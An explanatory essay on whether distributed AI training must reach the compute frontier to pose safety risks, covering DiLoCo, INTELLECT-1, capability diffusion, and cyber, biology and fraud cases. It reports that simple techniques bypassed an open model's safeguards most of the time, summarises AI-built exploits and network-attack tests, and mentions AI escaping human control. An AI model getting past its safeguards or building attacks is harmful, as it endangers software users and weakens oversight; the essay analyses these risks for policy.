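# Whether distributed training must reach the frontier to pose safety risks

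## What is distributed training, and what frontier is it measured against?

Distributed training is a way of building one AI model on computers at several distant sites instead of in a single data centre. The sites may belong to one company that cannot get enough electricity in any one place, or to many owners who lend their machines over the public internet. Interest grew after late 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind showed that the sites could exchange several hundred times less data than before. Distributed training matters for AI safety because many proposals for overseeing powerful AI assume that building it takes a few very large data centres, which governments can find and watch.

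### Training compute

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

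A simple rule gives the total to a good approximation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting the work done on each token. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens the compute C is:

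C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and real training runs usually achieve 20 to 60% of that. At 40%, one H100 would need almost five years to train this model.

The rule holds up well on much larger models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 given by a detailed count that allowed for the length of the training texts. Meta used 16,384 H100s; one chip would have taken some 3,000 years. The main adjustment is for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for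 each token, so N counts only the active ones.

Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Everything afterwards is post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In RL, a program or another model scores the model's many attempts at a task, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of its pre-training compute. The share can be much higher when developers rely heavily on RL. Post-training took about 20% of the compute for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. RL also takes more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*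 (2026) counts about ten operations per parameter for each token the model generates: two for the forward pass that produces it, two for another pass that compares it with a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for the update.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. However, hosting companies that own such chips can offer an open-weight model to their customers.

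### How distant sites train one model

No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then computes a gradient, a list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's errors on that text. The gradients are averaged, every copy is updated with the same change, and the process repeats with the next batch.

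This exchange happens at every step, and for a large model it can involve hundreds of gigabytes. Inside a data centre, special cables carry up to 3.2 terabits per second between machines. Internet links between sites are around a thousand times slower. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, processing a batch takes 4 seconds and synchronising the copies over the internet takes 60, so the chips spend only 6.25% of their time training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates in its survey *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years with a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. One slow or broken machine also holds up all the others.

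The obvious remedy is to synchronise less often, but done naively this lets the copies drift apart and the model suffers. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a version that works. Its name stands for "distributed low-communication", and it runs in rounds:

1. Every site starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, typically 500, using a standard training algorithm.
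3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences.
4. A second algorithm uses the average to update the shared model, which goes back to every site for the next round.

DiLoCo differs from plain averaging in its second algorithm. Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50 and two sites finish at 0.54 and 0.58. Plain averaging would set it to 0.56. DiLoCo combines the average change of 0.06 with the changes from earlier rounds, a technique known as momentum. The new value may be above or below 0.56. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, this produced clearly better models than averaging alone.

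The main test of DiLoCo used eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and time, while communicating 500 times less. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, synchronising every 500 steps raises the share of chip time spent on useful work from 6.25% to over 97%.

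These first models were tiny, none above 400 million parameters, and later work shows that the method makes training less efficient. In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on machines in Canada, Finland and two US states, which worked independently for about 67 minutes between synchronisations. In their tests at this size, synchronising every 500 steps gave a worse perplexity (11.14) than ordinary training with the same compute (10.52). Synchronising every 125 steps closed more than half of the gap. Adding sites also reduces efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. A project with enough machines could make up for this loss.

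In the original method, sites still have to wait for each other at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this wait by having a central program merge whatever updates have arrived and letting late or broken sites catch up. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. On standard tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training.

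All of these versions still require each site to have enough memory for a complete copy of the model. For large models, this rules out most home computers. Some groups are trying to avoid this requirement by splitting the model itself between machines.

### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues argue that policy discussions often confuse two different kinds of project that use the same methods. They call a run "distributed" when a central organisation coordinates training across its distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the computers and no central body is in charge. Many other writers use "distributed training" for both and treat decentralised training as one variety of it, which is convenient when discussing what the technique makes possible.

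OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an example of the first kind. *GPT-4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the model needed more compute than before and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI therefore trained it across several clusters, but the distances between them are not public.

INTELLECT-1 is the usual example of the second kind. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, the figures used in the calculation above. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how 30 independent providers on three continents contributed machines, which joined and left during training. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent one to seven minutes synchronising.

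At its largest, the run used 14 machines with eight H100s each, rather than a crowd of home computers. A startup, Prime Intellect, led the project, and a master record tracked which machines were still working. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no project had become fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025, though some startups aim for this. The distinction is still useful for safety, because a truly decentralised run would have no company or other party that a government could question or order to stop, as it could with OpenAI when OpenAI spreads a run over several sites.

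### Two meanings of "the frontier"

People usually measure distributed training against the "frontier" of AI, which can mean either the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a model or the highest level of capability any model has reached. A sub-frontier model is one less capable than the best model of its time. The two meanings often pick out the same models, because more compute has generally produced better ones. But GPT-5 succeeded GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's leading model despite using less training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, this was because OpenAI had concentrated on improving post-training.

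DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. In 2026 another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, drew a reaction similar to DeepSeek's. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, judged that in coding sessions it matched the best public models from the first quarter of the year, according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. At the time, US export controls were limiting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes as a constant topic among those companies.

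So a developer can be far from the compute frontier but fairly near the capability frontier. This is partly because, as Epoch AI notes, developers with little compute can copy the innovations of those with more and train on text that their models produce, a practice called distillation. They can also skip some of the experiments needed to find out what works. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but figures for training compute normally cover only a model's final training run.

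These examples show that a shortfall in compute, by itself, is a poor measure of the shortfall in capability. They don't show that distributed runs are close to the capability frontier today. The companies involved had large clusters of their own, and INTELLECT-1 was far behind in both compute and capability. Epoch AI rates it at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

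### The dispute

Some people think distributed runs will matter for safety only when they rival the largest clusters. At the end of 2025, the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models, so on this view there is little to worry about yet. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could oversee AI compute, made a version of this argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said that fears about the method were overstated because only around a dozen companies own enough compute to train a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track these companies through their chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute.

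This is a good answer to whether someone could secretly train a model at the frontier, but it is less clear that it answers the question about safety. To conclude that no distributed run is dangerous because none is near the frontier, one has to assume that the danger is found only at the frontier. Some laws rest partly on a similar idea. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

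Those who doubt the added premise accept that internet runs are small. They name three ways in which a small run might be enough.

The first is that software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, steadily reduces the compute required for any given capability. A much smaller project may later be able to reach a level that only the largest clusters can reach today. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised runs will match frontier compute this decade, but expects that, with these gains and better chips, they will "not trail that far behind". Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* goes further about open models in general, and suggests that whatever appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

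Another route is to fine-tune an open-weight model, since someone else has already done the pre-training. Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, within the range of the largest pre-training runs that groups had completed over the internet by the end of 2025. Distributed groups could therefore supply enough compute for fine-tuning on this scale, but their sites would also need enough memory to hold the model, and compute alone does not determine whether the result is more dangerous than the original.

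The third possibility is to take a sub-frontier model and improve it through post-training, especially RL. Most of the computation in RL goes to generating attempts, and Kryś and colleagues estimate that a model can easily make a thousand forward passes for every update to its parameters. The machines that generate attempts need to send back only text and scores, so ordinary internet connections are enough. These machines can also be much simpler. A single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1. The Transformer article is otherwise reassuring but treats RL as an exception, because RL might remove the need for the large facilities and heavy fibre-optic links that make distributed training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI quoted in the article, cautioned that this was highly uncertain because researchers understood the new kind of training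 less well than the old.

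## Does danger depend on an absolute level of capability or on distance from the frontier?

People commonly judge whether an AI model is dangerous in two ways. On the absolute view, a model that can help a novice attack a power grid is dangerous regardless of what other models exist. On the relative view, a weaker model matters less because defenders can use stronger ones to block the harm it could do.

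If danger depends on distance from the frontier, a distributed run with a thousandth of the leading compute stays fairly safe for as long as it remains that far behind. With an absolute threshold, that gap only delays the danger, because the compute needed to reach any fixed capability keeps falling.

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target and can concentrate on the largest and most expensive systems. A government that wants to stop a novice from engineering smallpox has a fixed-capability target, which gets harder to meet every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept dropping. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough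 land. Real nuclear controls never faced this problem. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they were still very costly, and governments could enforce them only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Much existing policy treats large amounts of compute as a similar bottleneck. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) called this the "Big Compute" paradigm. He thought it was well founded for the largest models, but warned that smaller models with dangerous capabilities could escape rules based only on compute.

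In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander also defends the relative view, applying it to the risk that AI systems themselves seize power. He puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If developers can align the closed models, meaning make them reliably do what people intend, those models will have six months to warn of a dangerous open model and prepare for it, and they should still have the advantage afterwards. The argument depends heavily on alignment succeeding, and Alexander concedes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. Toner is more pessimistic. She thinks societies can often adapt to new tools in the hands of criminals, but doubts that adapting will work against machines more capable than people.

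### How capabilities spread

Heim and Pilz, who told Transformer that fears about distributed training were overstated, are also two of the three researchers behind a simple model that helps to compare the two views. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money a developer spends and work towards the performance of the finished AI model:

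1. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b operations: b = f_h(i). The function f_h stands for the price performance of hardware.
2. That budget produces a model with performance p = f_a(b). The function f_a stands for the efficiency of the training algorithms.
3. Putting the two together gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), or p = f_c(i) for short. Pilz and colleagues call f_c "compute efficiency".
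4. Chips and algorithms both improve, so f_c rises over time, and the same investment i gives a higher p next year than this year.

Performance here means something developers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

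Progress in AI has an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cost less, and a performance effect, which means a given sum buys a better model. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The same progress that helps small developers catch up with last year's frontier also helps large ones move ahead.

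Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of developer: large compute investors, who push the frontier forward; secondary actors with moderate budgets; and individuals or small groups with very little compute. Each developer's budget stays the same from one period to the next. An unspecified "Capability X" appears in any model that passes a certain level of performance. Their diagram has no numbers, but suppose, for illustration, that the three budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000, and that the cost of reaching Capability X falls a hundredfold each period.

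| Period | Cost of Capability X | Who can train a model that has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | Nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | The large investor |
| 2 | $10 million | The large investor and the secondary actor |
| 3 | $100,000 | All three |

Large investors reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Everyone faces the same curve at any given moment, so the investor with the biggest budget gets the highest performance and passes each threshold before the others. The capabilities then spread, because the threshold stays fixed while the curve keeps rising, and smaller and smaller budgets become enough. In the example, the large investor is still far ahead in period 3, when it spends 10,000 times what Capability X then costs, but its lead doesn't stop the individual from having Capability X.

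If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches it log(k)/log(g) years after the leader. With a thousandth of the budget and a tenfold fall in cost each year, the delay is three years. Distributed training can shorten this delay by letting people pool their resources. A hundred small groups that train one model together have a hundred times the budget of one group, minus what they lose to slow connections, and can reach the capability as early as a much richer developer would.

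So the model gives some support to both views. The leaders stay ahead, as the relative view requires, but the others eventually reach any fixed level of capability. Pilz and colleagues conclude that if the worst risks come from the most capable models, overseeing the largest investors will address them "at least for a time".

### What the model leaves out

The basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to better methods, and that they use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions.

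AI companies raised their spending about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase among the largest investors. Higher spending lets the leaders reach each new capability sooner but does not delay anyone else, so the lag between the leaders and the rest grows.

Leading developers also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. To use a secret method, smaller developers have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows it or discover it themselves.

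The third assumption matters most. When a large developer publishes its model's parameters, or a thief steals them, other people get the capability without paying to train a model. Pilz and colleagues note that publication is irreversible.

A large lead may be of little use if there is a ceiling on how good a model can be at a task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending much more on them now improves them very little. If a harmful capability has a ceiling like this, smaller developers eventually catch up and the leaders no longer have a better model to defend with, though they may still be able to run many more copies.

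The first conclusion also has exceptions. Some dangerous models might be specialised and need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues suggest that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. Also, the first developer to train a model with a dangerous capability may not discover that capability until the public has the model, if it hasn't tested the model thoroughly.

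### The preparation window

Defenders have time to prepare between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability without safeguards, because they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Pilz and colleagues call this time the "critical period", and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the general aim as reducing the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They argue that this becomes more important as the number of developers grows, because it gets harder to control what each of them builds.

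Defenders can use the window only if someone notices the capability, so Pilz and colleagues want large developers to test their models and share the results with governments. Defenders then have to put protections in place before the window closes. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how to recover from major attacks. She stresses that she is not an expert in the field and that these suggestions are only a sketch.

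Toner sees two ways to lengthen the window. One is to delay when everyone has the capability. She opposes trying to delay this indefinitely, which she thinks would be ineffective and oppressive, but welcomes delays of months or years before comparable open-weight models appear. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compatible system of tiers, in which a model's openness depends on a risk assessment and evidence of safety. The other way is to start the window earlier, by forecasting a capability before any model fully has it.

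Toner admits that this approach can fail if the window is too short, the changes are too difficult, or several threats arrive at once. She adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. That would leave little or no window, because the models would already be on people's computers. Post-training is a particular concern because it can improve a model long after its release.

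Toner also responds to the argument that the frontier is what matters because defenders can use the best models against weaker ones. She agrees that this will work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of preparing for a capability's spread. A commenter on her essay similarly wrote that using frontier models against trailing ones "isn't a free lunch".

### Software flaws, where a lead helps

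Software security is a good test of the relative view because attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the company that wrote the code, and the company can fix the flaw if it looks first.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks with little human help. Anthropic warned at the launch that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It kept the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to large technology companies and other organisations so that they could search their own code and open-source software for flaws before such abilities spread.

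Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared what happened next at large US firms that had access and Chinese technology firms that did not. The US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer than before to fix them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds from 1.4%.

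In that last result, the share of flaws that were exploited fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody exploited, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. This is still good news for defenders, since every disclosure tells attackers where to look, and the extra disclosures could easily have led to extra attacks. Most of the fall in the share was in flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, as one would expect if the firms were finding flaws before attackers did. Mosk's data cover fixes that companies released and cannot show whether users installed them.

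Results for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, look much worse. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month. The difficulty had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

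By November the backlog was much larger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Its public register contained 5,276 that Garrity counted as real and distinct, and only 217 of these had been fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic had noted in May that some projects repair flaws without announcing it. The contrast with Mosk's firms still makes sense, because a large company can tell its staff to repair its own product, while an outsider can only report flaws to the volunteers who maintain a project.

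The window was also short. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that this model could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI also found the model very capable. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured how far GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier in cyber capabilities.

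*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows how attackers can use a defender's discoveries. Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before most users receive them. GLM-5.3 identified the flaws behind these fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of compute. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore exploit flaws that a defender found with a stronger one, until users install the update.

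No disaster immediately followed the release of GLM-5.3. A few weeks later, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been open-weight in April. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but was "nervous about it" and wondered whether "fine" was the right word. Defenders' preparations may have helped prevent a disaster, and Lambert points out that an attacker who has found a flaw still needs several other steps to go right. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered, so the absence of disaster in the first weeks is only weak evidence for the relative view.

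### Biology, where it may not

Pilz and colleagues use biology as their example of a field that may favour attack. They write that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Part of the problem is that physical defences take a long time. A company can copy a software fix to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Even if a model designed a good vaccine in an afternoon, most of this work would remain. The attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, even if defenders have better ones, so this case is much closer to the view that danger depends on an absolute level of capability.

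Defenders can still use the window to prepare, even if their better models help them less. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who has the necessary knowledge from making a pathogen. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks, and vaccines or treatments that work against many pathogens. Few of these measures require the defender to have a better AI model than the attacker, but they do require governments to start early. Toner thought the window for known pathogens had already opened when she wrote, because OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

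Alexander is less worried about biology, for a different reason. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small AI-assisted attack would alarm governments into acting before a large one was possible.

This depends on the small attack coming first. Hacking happens every day, so if criminals' tools improve gradually, the damage should grow gradually too. Bioterrorism is rare, and Alexander acknowledges that AI might go from helping modestly to helping a great deal without anyone attempting an attack in between. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would provide enough warning. But an increase in hacking would not necessarily lead governments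 to screen DNA orders or stockpile masks.

### Which models count as dangerous?

So far, a dangerous model has been one that can itself help someone to do serious harm. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses a much wider definition. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later decided that they needed to. For this purpose, a system is "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

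- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
- People could modify it to cause such harm directly.
- People could modify it to help develop such a system.

Barnett sets such a broad limit because mistakes are hard to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding, but running the finished model may take only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models fit into about one terabyte, and there is no reliable way to prove that someone has deleted every copy. A model that can automate AI research is especially worrying because its users could find better algorithms just by running it. Barnett lists distributed training as one of the main ways people could build a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters.

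*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) falls between the absolute and relative views. It is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework estimates risk from what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how resilient society is, so the same capability can be acceptable at one time and unacceptable at another. It also recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

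The answer depends heavily on the definition. Suppose that in 2028 a group trains a model over the internet that is as good at hacking as Mythos was in April 2026, but the leading companies' models are by then far better at it.

| What makes a model dangerous | Is the 2028 model dangerous? |
|---|---|
| Being at or near the frontier | No |
| A fixed capability, as in Toner's essay | Yes, if this level of hacking was dangerous in 2026 |
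| Capability weighed against resilience, as Tse and colleagues propose | It depends on how well people have repaired and protected their software by 2028 |
| Barnett's four conditions | Yes, if its attacks could be catastrophic, and so is a weaker model that people could bring up to the same level |

Barnett's definition, in the last row, lowers the danger threshold the most. It lowers the threshold by however much further training can add to a model's abilities. As training methods improve, the threshold falls again, so a model that was safe when released can become dangerous even though its original parameters are unchanged.

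Taken literally, the definition is too broad. With enough compute, people could turn almost any model into almost any other, and Barnett does not say how much modification is too much. A usable rule would need a limit, such as a small fraction of the cost of training the dangerous model from scratch.

The condition about AI research also partly brings back the relative view. A model that speeds up research adds little for a company that already has a better one, but might add a great deal for a group with nothing comparable. Such a model would matter even more if governments had agreed to stop work at the frontier, as Barnett wants them to be able to do. Developers who complied would stop improving their models, while cheaper chips and better algorithms could still help everyone else catch up. Pilz and colleagues give a similar warning about long pauses. Barnett's proposed agreement would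 therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and distributed training.

Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where the important thresholds are, or how to measure whether a system could set off catastrophically dangerous AI development. Barnett therefore proposes acting early and erring on the side of caution. However, a lower threshold would restrict more harmless models and ordinary research.

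## Which dangers could come from models below the frontier?

The harms people fear from AI require very different levels of ability. A cloned voice has to fool one worried relative for a few minutes, but an AI system that escaped human control would have to outlast everyone trying to stop it.

Models below the frontier also differ widely in how far behind they are. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, built by well-funded Chinese companies, are months behind the best closed models. INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, is much further behind. Results for the two Chinese models show what a model below the frontier can do, but no model trained over the internet had come close to either by the end of 2025.

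### Fraud, impersonation and disinformation

These harms require a model that can write fluent messages, or imitate a face or voice, well enough to deceive people who are not expecting a fake. The model doesn't need to plan for hours or know anything obscure. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the US research organisation RAND, argues that models small enough to run on consumer devices can already deceive people this way, and that rules aimed at large amounts of compute miss these models. Puri calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters.

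Part of the case rests on test scores for over 5,000 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Each score is an average of six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and reasoning. The model size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That is a middling score, since the best model had 52%. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

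A model can shrink tenfold without its training compute falling as much, because compute also depends on the amount of training data. Under the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, halving the number of parameters N and doubling the number of training tokens D leaves training compute C unchanged. Developers of open models have been training on more data per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Puri's figures are therefore better evidence that good models need less compute to run than that they need less compute to train. For fraud, the compute needed to run a model matters more, because a criminal can download a model instead of training one. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

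Experiments with people suggest that small models are good enough for several kinds of deception. Puri cites a study in which participants trying to spot fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners in another study did about as well at detecting synthetic speech, some of it from models with fewer than 10 million parameters. In a third study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that were as persuasive as those of many larger models. This may be an example of the ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. If there is a limit to how persuasive a short message can be, a frontier model adds little over a smaller one.

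Puri then estimated how much computing power whole campaigns would need, starting from real cases such as automated posting around the Brexit referendum and a scam that cost a company millions of dollars. Puri broke each campaign into the texts, images and recordings it required, and measured the work of producing each one on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. Repeated simulations varied details such as model size and message length. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle most of the estimated workloads. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates. US export controls restricted neither chip.

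These simulations assume that a model under 30 billion parameters is capable enough. Puri concedes that this is "not totally proven", but thinks the trend in test scores suggests that such models will soon be good enough if they aren't already. The simulations measure only the cost of producing the material, not its effect. A desktop computer could write as many posts as there were in the Brexit campaign, some 50,000 to 100,000, but they wouldn't necessarily change anyone's vote. Fraudsters also need working phone numbers, bank accounts and people to collect the money, which a language model doesn't provide.

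Real cases confirm that criminals use AI for fraud, but the model is seldom known. According to Puri, the FBI counted $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023 and named generative AI as a key driver. The model is known for DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. It used a variant of a lightweight image model, and copies of the app are still used for sexual extortion.

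Distributed groups could also train a model for this sort of work. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, not much more than the 6 × 10^22 used to train INTELLECT-1. A group would not need to be near the frontier to do this, though it would have little reason to when similar models are free to download.

### Cyberattacks

Some hacking is easy, such as finding a password that a company has left exposed. Hard hacks require discovering an unknown flaw in well-defended software, building a working attack (an exploit) and moving through a network without getting caught.

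Kimi K3 is a good example of a strong sub-frontier model in mid-2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish its parameters. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

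| | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | ExploitBench score | Flaws that led to full control (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 76.2% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32.2% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier | 11 | 24.4% | 0 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models managed it in six and seven. An attacker can often try ten times, so a low success rate can understate the danger. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They also note that the simulation was easier than a real network because it had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained an attack route that its designers had deliberately included.

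For a criminal without special access, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the US models was smaller than the one in the table. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general coding ability would suggest. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain a lot of programming but very little hacking. If this explanation is right, distillation transfers only the abilities that the stronger model's owner lets users see.

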